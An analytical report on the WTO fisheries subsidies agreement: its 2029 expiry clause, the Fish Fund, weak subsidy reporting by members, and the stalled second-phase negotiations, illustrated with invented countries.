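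Judging by past agreements, it is unlikely that every WTO member will ratify this one. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) points out that the whole membership has never ratified any new WTO agreement or amendment. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, applies an amended version of the WTO's intellectual-property agreement, with easier rules on importing patented medicines, while neighbouring Ghana applies the original. The blog considers that mismatch harmless in practice. A mismatch over fish could do more damage, because two neighbours may fish the same stock when only one has had to withdraw its subsidies.

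### What Article 12 requires

Unless the General Council decides otherwise, the agreement ends automatically if members do not adopt "comprehensive disciplines" by 15 September 2029, four years after it entered into force.

Members need only adopt the second-phase rules by the deadline to keep the 2022 Agreement in force. South Centre explains that adoption means approving a text, while ratification comes later and is not required. If ministers approved the text on 14 September 2029 and no government ever ratified it, the 2022 Agreement would still become permanent.

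The treaty does not define "comprehensive". The best guide is the decision by which ministers adopted the agreement, which Guglya reads together with Article 12. That decision calls for further limits on "certain forms" of subsidy that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing, with suitable terms for developing countries. The ministers' earlier mandate had asked for "comprehensive and effective" rules, but Article 12 omits "effective". South Centre concludes that a broad but weak text might be enough. Members would probably settle the question by stating in the new text that it satisfies Article 12, since any government that disagreed could refuse to adopt the text.

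If members adopt nothing and the General Council does not act, the agreement's three bans and extra reporting duties end, along with the Committee on Fisheries Subsidies it created. The older SCM Agreement would still apply to fishing subsidies, with all its difficulties. Article 12 has no provision for disputes still under way or for money left in the fund that helps poorer members comply. The agreement could also expire before members carry out the full review of how well it is working, which is scheduled for 2030.

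The General Council can prevent the treaty's expiry with one decision, and Article 12 does not limit how long an extension could last. But in practice the Council decides by consensus, so Indonesia, which has never accepted the treaty, could block an extension.

Deleting the clause would be much slower. At a General Council meeting in July 2025, one government proposed that the agreement, its committee and the fund should continue whatever happened in the second phase of talks. South Centre argues that this would need a formal amendment, accepted by two-thirds of members. The agreement itself took 39 months to reach that threshold. At the same pace, an amendment adopted after mid-June 2026 would take effect too late to stop the clause from applying. Many members thought the matter could wait for the next ministerial conference, which will probably be in 2028.

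### Who loses if the agreement lapses?

The argument for the clause is that governments had missed every earlier deadline in these talks without consequence. A USTR fact sheet, issued when the United States still wanted ambitious further rules, presents the clause as a way to maintain momentum. South Centre defends it from the developing countries' side, arguing that WTO rules are very hard to change once in force, so without an expiry date, members might be stuck with an agreement that leaves most harmful subsidies alone. It advises developing countries not to give the clause up early and would like to see similar clauses in other WTO agreements.

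The expiry clause puts pressure only on governments that want to keep the agreement. For example, a government might spend $500 million a year subsidizing its fleet, of which the 2022 bans affect $5 million and the second phase would affect $300 million. If it blocks the second phase and the agreement lapses, it can spend the $5 million again, so the clause gives it no financial reason to compromise.

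A small island state, by contrast, has few subsidies to lose, and it values being able to threaten the subsidies of foreign trawlers that fish illegally in its waters. As September 2029 approaches, the country with the large fleet can offer to support an extension in return for weaker second-phase rules or an unrelated concession, such as one on farm trade. The Pacific governments that insisted on an expiry date may then have to make concessions to postpone it.

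Besides the money at stake, fear of blame probably gives the deadline some force. The largest subsidizers have all accepted the agreement, and none would want to be blamed for destroying the WTO's first environmental treaty. Fear of another failure had a similar effect in Geneva in 2022. But governments can easily share the blame when several of them are blocking the second phase for different reasons.

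Article 12 only sets out what happens if members fail to agree on further rules. The instruction to keep negotiating is in the ministers' 2022 decision, in which they asked for recommendations in time for the next conference. At that conference, in early 2024, they agreed on no further rules. *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court* slightly overstates Article 12 by describing it as requiring members to keep negotiating.

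The possibility of an extension weakens the clause further. Governments that expect the General Council to extend the agreement at the last minute have less reason to finish the second phase, while those that don't must take seriously any member's threat to block an extension. The clause seems more likely to keep the subject on the agenda than to produce a deal. An extension agreed late in 2029 looks more likely than a strong second-phase text, provided no government demands too much in return for it.

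### Earlier WTO provisions that expired

The 1995 agreement on textiles and clothing ended under its own terms on 1 January 2005, so South Centre isn't quite right to call automatic termination unprecedented among the WTO's multilateral agreements on goods. But that agreement is a poor guide to 2029, because it was meant to phase out import quotas over ten years and its expiry marked the end of that process.

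The closer precedent is in the SCM Agreement, which originally exempted certain subsidies from challenge by other governments, including some aid for research, for poor regions and for adapting factories to new environmental rules. The exemption applied for five years from 1995. The members' subsidies committee could have extended it but did not agree to do so. It lapsed at the end of 1999, and members have not revived it. The promise not to tax electronic transmissions lapsed in much the same way in March 2026.

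In both cases the provision expired by default and needed a consensus to survive, as the 2022 Agreement does. The Agreement's prospects may be even worse than this precedent suggests. The permitted category protected governments that wanted to subsidize, so it had some defenders in finance and industry ministries. Those ministries will regain freedom to subsidize if the fisheries agreement lapses. But the 2022 Agreement is far better known than the permitted category ever was, and Okonjo-Iweala has made it one of the WTO's main achievements.

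### The Fish Fund

A government that accepts the agreement may also have to draw up a list of its fishing subsidies for the first time, change its laws and get its fisheries and trade ministries to share records. The agreement therefore provides for a voluntary fund, known as the Fish Fund, to help developing members. The WTO houses the fund and runs it with the FAO, the World Bank Group and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects. These three partners help to assess proposals. Peru and Australia co-chair the fund's steering committee.

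By July 2026, 18 WTO members had given or promised nearly 15.9 million Swiss francs (about $20 million) to the Fish Fund, according to EIN Presswire's *WTO Fish Fund to support 17 more members*. In South Centre's list of earlier pledges, Spain and Germany pledged the most, at €2 million each, while Liechtenstein pledged 40,000 francs. China and the United States, two of the largest subsidizers, are not among the donors.

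Members can apply for up to $50,000 to assess their needs, or up to $300,000 to carry out particular provisions (EIN Presswire, *Fish Fund launches second Call for Proposals*). The steering committee approved 26 grants in November 2025 and 17 more in July 2026. The 43 grants total about $5.1 million for 41 members (WTO, *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee*, 2026), an average of just under $120,000 per grant. African members received 14 of them, worth about $1.6 million (Chibuzor and Erobomhan, *WTO Fish Fund to Support Nigeria, Others*, 2026). Nigeria's grant pays for a national review of its subsidies, fisheries laws and management.

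Most of the results so far are administrative. EIN Presswire's *Fish Fund supports Tonga's first notification under the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* reports that Tonga used the fund's help to hold a workshop for officials, compile its first inventory of fisheries subsidies and send the WTO its first report under the agreement. This is useful because a government needs to know which subsidies it pays before it can withdraw them. It doesn't put patrol boats at sea, and $300,000 would cover little of the cost of doing so.

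Zhao (2025), in *Promoting sustainable fishing*, finds several weaknesses in the fund's design, including unpredictable financing, applications that are hard for small administrations to complete, and vague rules about who gets priority. South Centre doubts that the money will last and calls it modest beside the world's fishing subsidies. The fund amounts to less than a thousandth of the $22 billion a year in subsidies that researchers class as harmful. But it pays for surveys, training and legal drafting and was not meant to replace the subsidies, so the comparison is a poor guide to whether it is large enough.

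No published estimate seems to exist of what developing members need in total. A rough calculation suggests that money is not yet the main constraint. If each of the 41 recipients now asked for a full project grant, the cost would be $12.3 million, and the fund has about $15 million in uncommitted contributions and pledges. Those grants would leave little for anyone else, and donors may hesitate to top up the fund as the agreement's possible expiry approaches.

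The pace of the grants is a more immediate problem. The fund aims to open at least two calls for proposals a year (WTO, 2026), but it opened only one in 2026, and the next is due in early 2027. The 2026 call took about five months from opening to approval. If the next call takes as long, governments that used their first grants to identify their needs will get money to address them around the middle of 2027, and their protection from complaints ends that September.

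## Whether governments report their subsidies

A government can challenge another's subsidy only if it knows the subsidy exists. The WTO has no inspectors to look for subsidies, so it relies on each member to report its own in documents called notifications. More than half the members missed the latest deadline. The 2022 Agreement depends on the same system for its data on fishing subsidies.

### What a report contains, and who might use it

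Article 25 of the SCM Agreement requires members to report every specific subsidy they pay. The treaty sets an annual deadline of 30 June, as Steel Market Update's *Trade Cases* (2016) explains, but in practice members owe a full report every two years. The report must describe the form, cost, purpose and duration of each subsidy, with statistics that let other governments judge its effect on trade. A government that pays no specific subsidies must confirm this in writing, in what trade officials call a "nil" notification.

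Suppose the invented country of Northland pays a fuel rebate of $200,000 a year to each of 100 trawlers. Its report would show a subsidy of $20 million. If the fleet's catch sells for $500 million, the subsidy is worth 4 per cent of the price. A country that imports Northland's fish could use that figure to support an extra duty of about 4 per cent, if it could also show that the imports were hurting its own producers. The report would save the importing country's investigators a good deal of work, though it would not be an admission that Northland had broken any rule.

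A government that reports its subsidies also attracts questions from other governments, which have much less to ask about if it sends no report. Japan and the United Kingdom, for example, had both sent written questions about Australia's 2023 report by the time the subsidies committee took it up in October 2024, according to the WTO's *Convening Notice* (2024).

A government that fails to report its subsidies faces no fine or loss of rights. Nineteen developing members received extra time, until the end of 2015, to abolish certain export subsidies. Four of them still owed the committee their final reports in April 2026, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

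Staying silent about a subsidy becomes riskier once another country opens an anti-subsidy investigation. If Northland refused to answer questions, the investigators could estimate the rebate from whatever facts they had, and might well put it above 4 per cent. But a government that expects no investigation has little to gain by reporting early.

Some governments don't report their subsidies because they can't easily compile the information. Northland's trade ministry would need figures from the tax office, the fisheries department and perhaps several provinces, and its officials would have to decide which payments were specific. The WTO's secretariat runs workshops to help. In the three-day programme for November 2026, officials work in small groups to identify the elements of a subsidy in different scenarios (WTO 2026). Only nine of the 33 members invited had said they would attend. Perhaps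 some ministries could not spare anyone for three days, but the low number also suggests that reporting is a low priority for many governments.

### The compliance record

By 30 October 2026, 73 members had sent the subsidy report due on 30 June 2025, and 93 had not. The WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) puts the response rate at 44 per cent, down from 77 per cent for the 1995 reports. In April, the chair of the subsidies committee urged 100 members to send their overdue reports, but only seven did so in the next six months.

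The comparison with 1995 somewhat exaggerates the decline if the 1995 figure includes reports that arrived years late. By April 2026, about 53 per cent of members had sent their 2023 reports and 78 members had not. If the 2025 reports follow the same pattern, late arrivals might add nine or ten percentage points to the current rate, but it would still be far below 77 per cent.

In another respect, the 44 per cent figure makes reporting look more widespread than it is. The WTO counts the European Union and each of its 27 states as separate members, and the committee had received the 2025 reports covering all 28. Only about 45 of the other 138 members had reported, or roughly a third.

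The largest fishing subsidizers, China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, had all sent their 2025 reports by April 2026. For them, the completeness of the reports matters more, and the response rate doesn't measure it. A nil notification counts the same as a full inventory, and a government that reports ten of its fifty programmes counts the same as one that reports all fifty.

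The committee examines reports by asking questions, which can take years. In October 2026 it was still examining Russia's report for 2019. By then a subsidy in the report may have expired or grown, and the fish stock it affected may have changed.

### Reporting another government's subsidies

If a member believes another has not reported a subsidy, it can ask that government to do so. If the government still does not report it, the first member can itself report the subsidy to the committee under Article 25.10, a step called counter-notification. The United States did this in October 2011, when it listed nearly 200 Chinese programmes.

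In 2016 the United States again named Chinese measures that it said China should have reported. China replied that many of them were not subsidies but guidance in its five-year plans, according to Steel Market Update. China had a legal point, because a plan that tells officials to favour steelmakers is not a financial contribution. But if a state bank then lends to a steelmaker below the market rate, the loan may well be a subsidy, and the plan is evidence of why the bank made it. Foreign governments can often read the published plan, but usually only the bank and the borrower know the terms of the loan.

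Counter-notification therefore works best against subsidies that a government has published somewhere, perhaps in an obscure provincial budget. It also takes lawyers and translators, which few members can afford. Even a well-documented counter-notification does not establish that the measure is a subsidy or oblige the other government to withdraw it.

Appleton's *Options for improving the transparency of fisheries subsidies*, written before the 2017 Buenos Aires conference, called compliance with reporting duties "notoriously low" and suggested combining any new duties with incentives to meet them. In November 2018 the United States, the European Union, Japan, Argentina and Costa Rica proposed sanctions for late reports under a range of WTO agreements. A government whose report was a year late would have been unable to have its diplomats chair WTO bodies, and after two years the WTO would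 have labelled it an inactive member. The African Group, India and Cuba objected that the sanctions would punish poor countries for lacking staff.

In a joint statement in January 2020, the American, European and Japanese trade ministers proposed a tougher penalty. A subsidy would become prohibited if another member counter-notified it and the government paying it did not supply the missing details in time. Unlike a ban on chairing committees, this would threaten the subsidy itself, so a finance ministry might care about it. It would not affect subsidies that other governments had failed to discover, and it would most help members with large research staffs.

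Members have adopted none of these penalties. Adopting any of them would require consensus, and most members are behind on their own reports.

### What the 2022 Agreement adds

A report under the SCM Agreement could tell Southland, Northland's invented neighbour, how much Northland spends on fuel rebates without revealing which fish the boats catch. Article 8 of the 2022 Agreement is meant to fill this gap. The only additional detail that a government must always give is the kind of fishing it subsidizes. "To the extent possible" it must also report:

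- the state of the stocks, how it judged them, and whether it shares them with other members;
- the conservation measures in place;
- the capacity of the fleet;
- the names and identification numbers of the subsidized vessels;
- the catch by species or group of species.

The vessel names may be the most useful item, because Southland could use them to work out which government to notify when it catches a subsidized trawler. Patrol services and campaigners could also compare the names with satellite tracks and blacklists.

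But Northland could probably avoid naming its trawlers. It could say that its tax office doesn't record refunds by vessel, or that tax law makes the refunds confidential, since Article 8 doesn't require governments to disclose confidential information. A cash grant for a new engine would be harder to keep anonymous, because someone has to approve it for a particular boat.

Governments can meet some of the other requirements with a link to an official website.

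| Information due | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Membership of RFMOs, with their rules, stock data and blacklists | When the agreement took effect, 15 September 2025 |
| Laws and other measures to carry out the bans; a description of the fisheries regime | 15 September 2026 |
| Vessels and operators that the government has found to be engaged in IUU fishing | Every year |
| Extra details about subsidized fishing | With the regular subsidy report, next due 30 June 2027 |

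Least-developed members, and developing members under the 0.8 per cent catch limit, need to send the extra details only every four years, but they must still file the basic subsidy report every two years. Naidu (2025), in *Reeling Towards Termination*, still expects the reporting duties to burden developing countries. The worry is reasonable for stock assessments, which cost much the same whether the fishery is rich or poor. The words "to the extent possible" give small fisheries departments some leeway, but also extend it to governments that could easily provide the data.

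India catches too much to qualify for the four-year reporting cycle, and it accepted the agreement only eight weeks before the September deadline for describing its laws. Participants at a webinar held after India joined stressed the need for reliable fisheries data and better reporting systems, according to IANS's *Experts deliberate on WTO fisheries subsidies pact, implementation challenges* (2026).

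Trade β Blog points out that the 42 members that have not accepted the agreement, including Indonesia, do not have to provide this additional information. Article 25 of the SCM Agreement still applies to them, so Indonesia must report its fishing subsidies but not the vessels that receive them.

### The committee's first review

The Committee on Fisheries Subsidies must meet at least twice a year and examine members' reports at least every two years. By the committee's first regular meeting, in May 2026, the agreement had been in force for more than seven months, but only 12 members had described the regional fisheries management organizations they belong to, according to the WTO. Pew (2026) lists providing this description among the tasks that members had to complete immediately.

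The next meeting was on 29 October, six weeks after the deadline for reporting laws and other measures. By then 28 members had sent 78 notifications. About 97 governments owed these reports, if the European Union reports once for all its states, so fewer than a third had sent anything.

The committee reviewed 34 of the notifications, from 20 members. According to the WTO's account of the meeting, 17 members described their RFMOs and 11 listed vessels and operators they had found engaged in IUU fishing. The account lists only Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland as describing both their fisheries laws and their measures to carry out the agreement.

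Among the largest subsidizers, the European Union, the United States, Japan and South Korea appear only in the RFMO group. China appears there too, and it also sent a list of offending vessels and operators. Such a list is a poor measure of how much illegal fishing there is, because governments don't have to investigate their own fleets, and a government that finds no offenders has none to report. The committee had not yet reviewed 44 notifications, which may include descriptions of laws from some of these governments.

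None of the categories reviewed in October covered the subsidies themselves. No government had missed a deadline for reporting the extra details, because these belong in the regular subsidy report, which was last due in June 2025, before the agreement took effect.

Attaching the details to an existing report saves work for governments that already send one. But it also carries over the old agreement's worst problem, which is that some governments don't report. A government that skips its subsidy report in 2027 will also leave out the vessel names and catch data, and Article 8 sets no penalty for this. Another member may ask it for the information or raise the matter in the committee.

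Reviews may also come late. Australia's report for 2023 came up for review about 16 months after the June deadline for that year. With a similar delay, other governments would get to question the first fishing details in October 2028, less than a year before the agreement is due to expire. The committee could review them sooner, at its October 2027 meeting, but in October 2026 members were still discussing the report forms and the review procedure.

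### Checking the reports against other sources

Even the reports that governments do send are hard to use together, because each covers a single member and mixes its fishing subsidies with all its other subsidies. The *Compilation of WTO Notifications on Fisheries Subsidies* (2021), by the think tank IISD, gathers the entries on marine fishing into one document for the negotiators.

The OECD's database is better for comparing countries because it sorts support into common categories. It can also record a general fuel-tax refund, which Northland would probably not have to report to the WTO. But its figures come mainly from governments, so it is unlikely to reveal a payment that a government is determined to hide.

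Global Trade Alert, an independent monitoring project, searches official announcements and other public records for new state measures that affect foreign businesses. It can find a grant that a ministry announced at home but never reported to the WTO. It is less likely to find a fuel-tax exemption from the 1980s that a government renews every year without announcement. An announced budget may also differ from what boat owners eventually receive.

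Besides receiving notifications, the WTO's secretariat studies each member's policies in periodic trade policy reviews. According to the United Nations, the WTO's environmental database for 2009 to 2024 held 1,342 fisheries measures from notifications and 1,468 fisheries entries from the reviews. The same measure can appear in both groups or in several reviews, and the entries include trade policies other than subsidies, so the larger second number doesn't prove that governments concealed anything.

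These sources differ in coverage and definition, so subtracting one from another doesn't give a total for unreported subsidies. WTO negotiators already use outside data. In June 2026 they heard experts from the FAO, the OECD and the secretariat present recent figures on fisheries and subsidies, according to the WTO's *Rules Negotiating Group Chair reports on fisheries subsidies negotiations, next steps* (2026). Such estimates can inform a negotiation, but a country that wants to challenge Northland's rebate still needs to know which trawlers received it.

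## The unfinished rules on overcapacity and overfishing, 2022–2026

Ministers dropped the overcapacity rule in Geneva in June 2022 but told negotiators to keep working on it. Negotiators have since produced a nearly complete draft that most members seem willing to accept. But the United States, India and Indonesia oppose it, and members have not negotiated its wording since the summer of 2025.

The three bans in the 2022 Agreement do not cover subsidies for ordinary fishing. The missing rule would restrict those subsidies before fleets grow too large and stocks shrink.

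### The draft of November 2024

Einar Gunnarsson, Iceland's ambassador, chaired the talks when they resumed in 2023. Irschlinger (2024), in *World Trade Organization Talks on Subsidies That Contribute to Overcapacity and Overfishing*, reports that members tried several other approaches that year but came back to the structure of the failed 2022 text. That structure combines a broad ban with an exemption for managed stocks and several for developing countries. Gunnarsson issued his last full draft on 29 November 2024, and Kanth (2024) reprints much of it in *WTO*.

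Article A.1 would ban subsidies to fishing "that contribute to overcapacity or overfishing". It lists eight kinds that count automatically: payments for boats, for machinery and gear, for fuel, ice and bait, for crews and insurance, for fishers' incomes, for fish prices, for support to vessels at sea, and for operating losses. A government could also challenge a subsidy that isn't on the list, but it would have to show that the subsidy led to too many boats or too much fishing. The draft allows income support that helps crews subsist during seasonal fishing closures, which would suit India because it has one every year.

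A government could keep any of these subsidies if it demonstrated that measures were in place to maintain the stocks at a biologically sustainable level. The 2022 text had the same exemption, but its weakness was that the measures did not have to work. Gunnarsson's draft addresses this by requiring some members to explain, within six months of starting a new subsidy programme, how their measures "ensure, or can reasonably be expected to ensure" a sustainable stock.

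The stricter test would apply to every developed member, and to developing members that are among the ten largest subsidizers, do significant fishing far from home, or have given up special treatment. Other developing members would only have to show, in their two-yearly subsidy reports, that they had measures in place. Both groups would report their conservation measures, the state of the stocks, their catches and their fleet capacity, and would have to answer other members' questions in writing.

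Even the stricter test lets a government pay a subsidy before explaining it, and no WTO body would have to approve the explanation. The WTO's secretariat would compile the ranking of subsidizers from totals that governments report themselves, so a developing country near tenth place could avoid the stricter test by reporting less.

Article A.2 deals with subsidies tied to fishing beyond a country's own waters. Many members wanted to ban these outright. Governments with distant-water fleets replied that such subsidies do no more harm than others if the stocks are managed. Under the compromise, members are to refrain from paying them "to the greatest extent possible", and to meet the stricter test if they pay them anyway. It would be very hard to prove that a government could have paid less, so only the test has much legal force. A developed member would have to pass that test for its other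 subsidies anyway.

The distant-water rule matters because of the sums involved. By Irschlinger's figures, fishing in other countries' waters brings in 15 per cent of the world's catch but gets 24 per cent of the subsidies that the new rules could cover. The high seas account for another 2.5 per cent of the catch and 5 per cent of the subsidies. But a general fuel rebate available to both distant-water trawlers and other boats would not count as tied to distant fishing.

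The exemptions for developing countries are broad. The durations below come from *Examining Key Steps in “Fish 2” negotiations* (Tipping and Irschlinger, 2026), and the shares come from Irschlinger's earlier estimates.

| Exempt fishing | How long | Share of world catch | Share of subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| By least-developed members | Until four years after they leave that category | 7% | 1.7% |
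| By other developing members with no more than 0.8% of the world's marine catch | As long as they stay below the limit | 9% | 5% |
| By developing members' small-scale and artisanal fishers | Permanently | 18% | 5% |
| By other developing members, in their own waters or under an RFMO | 10 years | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |

The two transition periods were still under negotiation, and both numbers are blank in Kanth's copy of the draft. The small-scale boats of small fishing nations are probably counted twice, so the three lasting exemptions cover at most 34 per cent of the catch and about 12 per cent of the subsidies. They are therefore a smaller loophole than they appear in the list, at least as a share of subsidies.

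After the ten years, a developing country would get two more years in which nobody could bring a complaint. It could also ask the fisheries committee for two extensions of two years each. A country that got both extensions could subsidize its industrial fleet for 16 years without facing a dispute.

The committee would review the rules after five years and could recommend caps or cuts if total subsidies had risen. Under Article E.1, the new rules would count as the "comprehensive disciplines" that the 2022 Agreement needs to remain in force beyond September 2029.

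### A large subsidizer and a small one

Suppose Northland, the invented country from earlier examples, is rich and pays its fuel rebate of $200,000 a year to each of 2,000 trawlers, or $400 million in all. At home, 1,000 trawlers catch cod under a strictly enforced limit and 600 catch hake from a shrinking stock. The other 400 fish in foreign waters. Fuel subsidies are on the list, so Northland must justify the rebate for each of these fisheries.

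The cod fishery is the easy case. Northland reports the size of the stock, the catch limit and the actual catch, explains why the limit works, and keeps paying $200 million in subsidies. This is sensible because the limit already protects the cod.

Northland cuts its hake quota and predicts that the stock will stop shrinking. If Southland doubts this, it can ask for details and then bring a complaint, and a panel would have to decide whether the prediction was reasonable. The word "maintain" should make the exemption hard to claim if the hake has already fallen below a sustainable level. But if the decline is recent, Northland has a fair chance of keeping the $120 million. If it loses, it can block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear the case.

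The trawlers abroad get $80 million. Northland must also show that the stocks they fish are managed, even though that is another government's job. If the coastal state has never surveyed its fish, the draft's reporting rules allow Northland to list the stock's status as "unknown". Northland would then struggle to explain why anyone should expect the stock to stay healthy. On a strict reading, the rebate for these boats would have to stop.

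Southland, a developing country, lands 0.3 per cent of the world's catch and spends $2 million a year on outboard motors for its fishers. Because its share is below the draft's 0.8 per cent threshold, it could keep subsidising the motors without a catch limit or a survey, though it would still have to report the subsidy. The motors could deplete the fish in Southland's bays, as the textbook model predicts, and the draft rules would not prevent this.

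If Southland's catch rose above 0.8 per cent for three years running, it would lose this exemption but could still subsidize small-scale fishing, under its own definition of the term. Its larger boats might lose their subsidies. The ten-year transition is open only to governments that ask for it within a year of the rules taking effect, so a country that outgrows the limit later could be too late to apply.

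### Does the sustainability exemption favour rich countries?

India's main objection is that rich countries could pass the sustainability test and keep their subsidies, while poor ones couldn't. Mukesh Bhatnagar of the Centre for WTO Studies in New Delhi says in Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) that developed countries would find it much easier to show their stocks are sustainable because they have already paid for surveys and fisheries management. A paper he co-wrote calls the result "business as usual" for the traditional big subsidizers.

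The test favors countries that have already spent money on science. A country with decades of survey data can fill in the report from existing files, while a country without such data must first hire biologists. The United States would probably pass easily for its Pacific coast, which is well managed.

The draft exempts least-developed members, small fishing nations and artisanal fishers, so most poor countries would never have to take the test. The test would mainly affect developing countries with large catches, such as India and Indonesia, and would cover only their bigger boats, after a transition of ten years or more. Both countries are poorer than Japan or the European Union, but a decade is long enough to begin surveying their main commercial stocks.

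Good data can also count against a subsidizer. The European Union has plenty of scientists in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, where far fewer stocks are sustainable. Other members could use those scientists' surveys as evidence to challenge a fuel subsidy. The outcome would depend on what a panel accepted as a reasonable expectation of sustainability, and a lenient panel might accept almost any recovery plan.

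The sustainability test is least useful to countries that object to subsidized competition rather than to overfishing, because it doesn't address who should get the fish. Most tuna stocks are in good shape, so the governments behind the big Asian tuna fleets could probably justify most of their subsidies. A Pacific island company that can't afford to compete with those fleets would be no better off.

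Dropping the exemption would also be difficult, because large subsidizers say that a general ban would be unworkable without one. Irschlinger thinks the draft's version is the strictest that members could converge on after years of talks, though not the most ambitious they considered. The exemption favours countries with good management, many of which are rich. Its more serious fault is that each government would judge its own management first, and other members would need time, money and evidence to dispute that judgment.

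### From Abu Dhabi to the deadlock of July 2025

Members came closest to a deal at the ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi in February and March 2024. They spent much of the first three days on the Pacific islands' worry that the rules would do too little for the environment. In the early hours of 1 March, Martin Eyjólfsson, the Icelandic official who ran the fisheries talks there, circulated a revised text. During the last hours, a group of members suggested further compromises, including an eight-year transition for developing countries.

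Irschlinger writes that members "came extremely close to consensus". They probably did, in the sense that few points were left unresolved and few governments objected, but under the consensus rule those few objections were enough to block an agreement.

Gunnarsson then tried to finish the work in the General Council. He issued new drafts in July and November 2024 for its July and December meetings, but members adopted neither. SeafoodSource's *WTO talks to recommence as US, Indonesia, India oppose current fish subsidies* says India blocked progress that year.

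The drafts had moved a long way towards the positions of countries like India. The February text confined the artisanal exemption to waters within either 12 or 200 nautical miles of the coast, with the choice still undecided. The July text dropped the distance limit, excluded only "industrialized" fishing, and lengthened the transition to ten years. Earlier drafts would have denied special treatment to countries that fish significantly in distant waters, but by July only countries that volunteered to give it up would lose it. Gunnarsson had also tightened the rules for the largest subsidizers.

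These concessions did not satisfy India, and they made the text more objectionable to the United States, which wanted the same rules for everyone. The United States had previously supported the draft, but in July 2025 it opposed having two sets of conditions, as Saving Seafood (2025) reported. On 14 July both countries opposed the draft, for different reasons. Gunnarsson announced that he would step down before the summer break, and Trade β Blog reported the next day that members had been advised to suspend the talks.

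In September the United States told members it would not consider the draft as a basis for further work. It asked them to "pause" and "reflect", and ruled out a deal by the next ministerial conference (Spiegelman 2025, *Calling for a different approach on 'Fish 2,' U.S. rules out deal*).

Kristen Hopewell, a trade scholar at the University of British Columbia, told Mongabay that only a handful of states were blocking the agreement, naming the United States, India and Indonesia. Third World Network reports that several other members opposed the draft in July 2025. Some of them may be glad to let larger countries take the blame. Even the majority's support is lukewarm; according to Bhatnagar, most members simply prefer an unambitious deal to further delay.

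### India's case for more time

India wants the countries that subsidized fishing most in the past to cut their subsidies first. It compares this with climate agreements, under which countries that have emitted more have greater responsibilities. The argument is stronger than it may look, because a trawler bought with a government grant 15 years ago can still catch fish after the grants stop. A ban that applied equally to all countries from now on would therefore preserve the advantage of those that have already built their fleets.

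India still asks for a transition of 25 years, nine years longer than the longest protection in the draft. In 2024 it also proposed that a country's exemptions should depend on how much it spends per fisher. India calculates that it spends $35 a year per fisher and that some developed countries spend up to $79,000. It still wants the rules to cover general fuel subsidies as well as specific ones. The April 2024 draft would at least have required governments to report general fuel subsidies where possible, but the November text does not include this requirement.

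India's per-fisher measure is hard to defend. A country that gives 3 million fishers $100 each for diesel spends $300 million, while one that gives 5,000 fishers $20,000 each spends $100 million. The measure would restrict the second country, although the first pays for three times as much diesel.

The measure targets the right kind of fleet, since industrial fishing receives 89 per cent of the subsidies in Irschlinger's data. But the draft already lets India support its small fishers permanently, so a 25-year exemption would mainly protect its larger boats. Xuefei Shi, a researcher affiliated with the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway, told SeafoodSource that India and Indonesia both have industrial fleets, and that small-scale boats also contribute substantially to overfishing.

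### Indonesia and the law of the sea

Indonesia also has a legal objection. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereign rights over the fish in its exclusive economic zone. In a statement at the Yaoundé conference in March 2026, quoted in *MC14* (Kanth 2026), Indonesia argued that WTO rules must not constrain how it "manages, supports, or enforces" in that zone. It added that coastal states pay for patrols and conservation while distant-water fleets cause much of the damage, and that WTO panels might rule that actions allowed by the Convention violate WTO rules.

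The strongest part of this argument is that a trade panel could end up reviewing Indonesian fisheries management. Under the draft, Indonesia could keep subsidizing its larger boats after the transition only if it showed that it had measures to maintain the stocks, and a panel would have to rule on this if another member disagreed. The Convention, by contrast, generally lets a coastal state refuse compulsory arbitration over how it manages the fish in its own zone.

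But the draft limits Indonesia's subsidies, not how it manages its waters. Indonesia could set any quota and let its own boats catch all of it. It would have to stop subsidizing them only if it couldn't show that the stock was managed. Governments often accept limits on domestic spending in trade agreements, and the draft lets the coastal state or an RFMO decide what stock level is sustainable. The two treaties do overlap, but a clause requiring panels to defer to coastal states' management decisions might resolve most of the overlap.

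Such a clause might not satisfy Indonesia, because it objects to more than the draft. In the passages Kanth quotes, Indonesia identifies the 2022 Agreement itself as a source of tension with the Convention. It says it may go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It also warns that fleets might claim access to other countries' zones based on "historical practices", although the subsidy bans wouldn't give anyone a right to fish there.

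Domestic politics probably matters at least as much. Antara News reports that Indonesia wants to ensure the 2022 Agreement fits a 2016 law on protecting fishers. Arie Prabawa, an Indonesian fisheries consultant, told SeafoodSource that small-scale fishing supplies roughly 80 per cent of the country's catch and depends heavily on subsidized diesel. Most of this fishing would qualify for the artisanal exemption if Indonesia defined it sensibly. A policy brief by researchers in Britain and Indonesia suggests moving money from free gillnets and unlimited fuel to selective gear and vessel buybacks, which would help the same communities without encouraging as much fishing.

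### The United States, China and the European Union

The United States has said less about its reasons. According to SeafoodSource, it now opposes any preferential treatment for developing countries. Mongabay notes that the US hasn't publicly specified its objections to the draft, and the State Department says it still supports "a meaningful outcome".

There is still a good case for the American position. Fish stocks shrink by the same amount whichever country pays for the fuel, and by Irschlinger's figures, developing members provide 60 per cent of the relevant subsidies, counting China, South Korea and Taiwan. The draft would apply the stricter test to a developed country with a tiny fleet, but not to a developing country that ranked eleventh among subsidizers and fished near home. Equal rules would remove that inconsistency, but they would also require a government with few fisheries officers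 to produce the same evidence as the United States, and most members seem very unlikely to accept that.

It isn't clear that better wording would bring the Americans back. An analyst in Geneva told SeafoodSource that their level of engagement was "the real question", and that they had not sounded enthusiastic even before Donald Trump's second term.

China would come under the stricter test anyway as one of the largest subsidizers. As a developing country, it could still claim the ten-year transition and the permanent exemption for small boats. Its September 2025 promise to forgo special treatment suggests that it would claim neither. But that promise was a political announcement, which is easier to reverse than the "binding commitment" the draft encourages governments to make.

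A written promise to give up special treatment might also help with a dispute over forced labour. The draft still contains an American proposal that governments report vessels suspected of using forced labour. Irschlinger writes that members expected to reconsider the proposal once "one specific developing country member" had given up special treatment. The description fits China, which opposed a similar clause in 2022.

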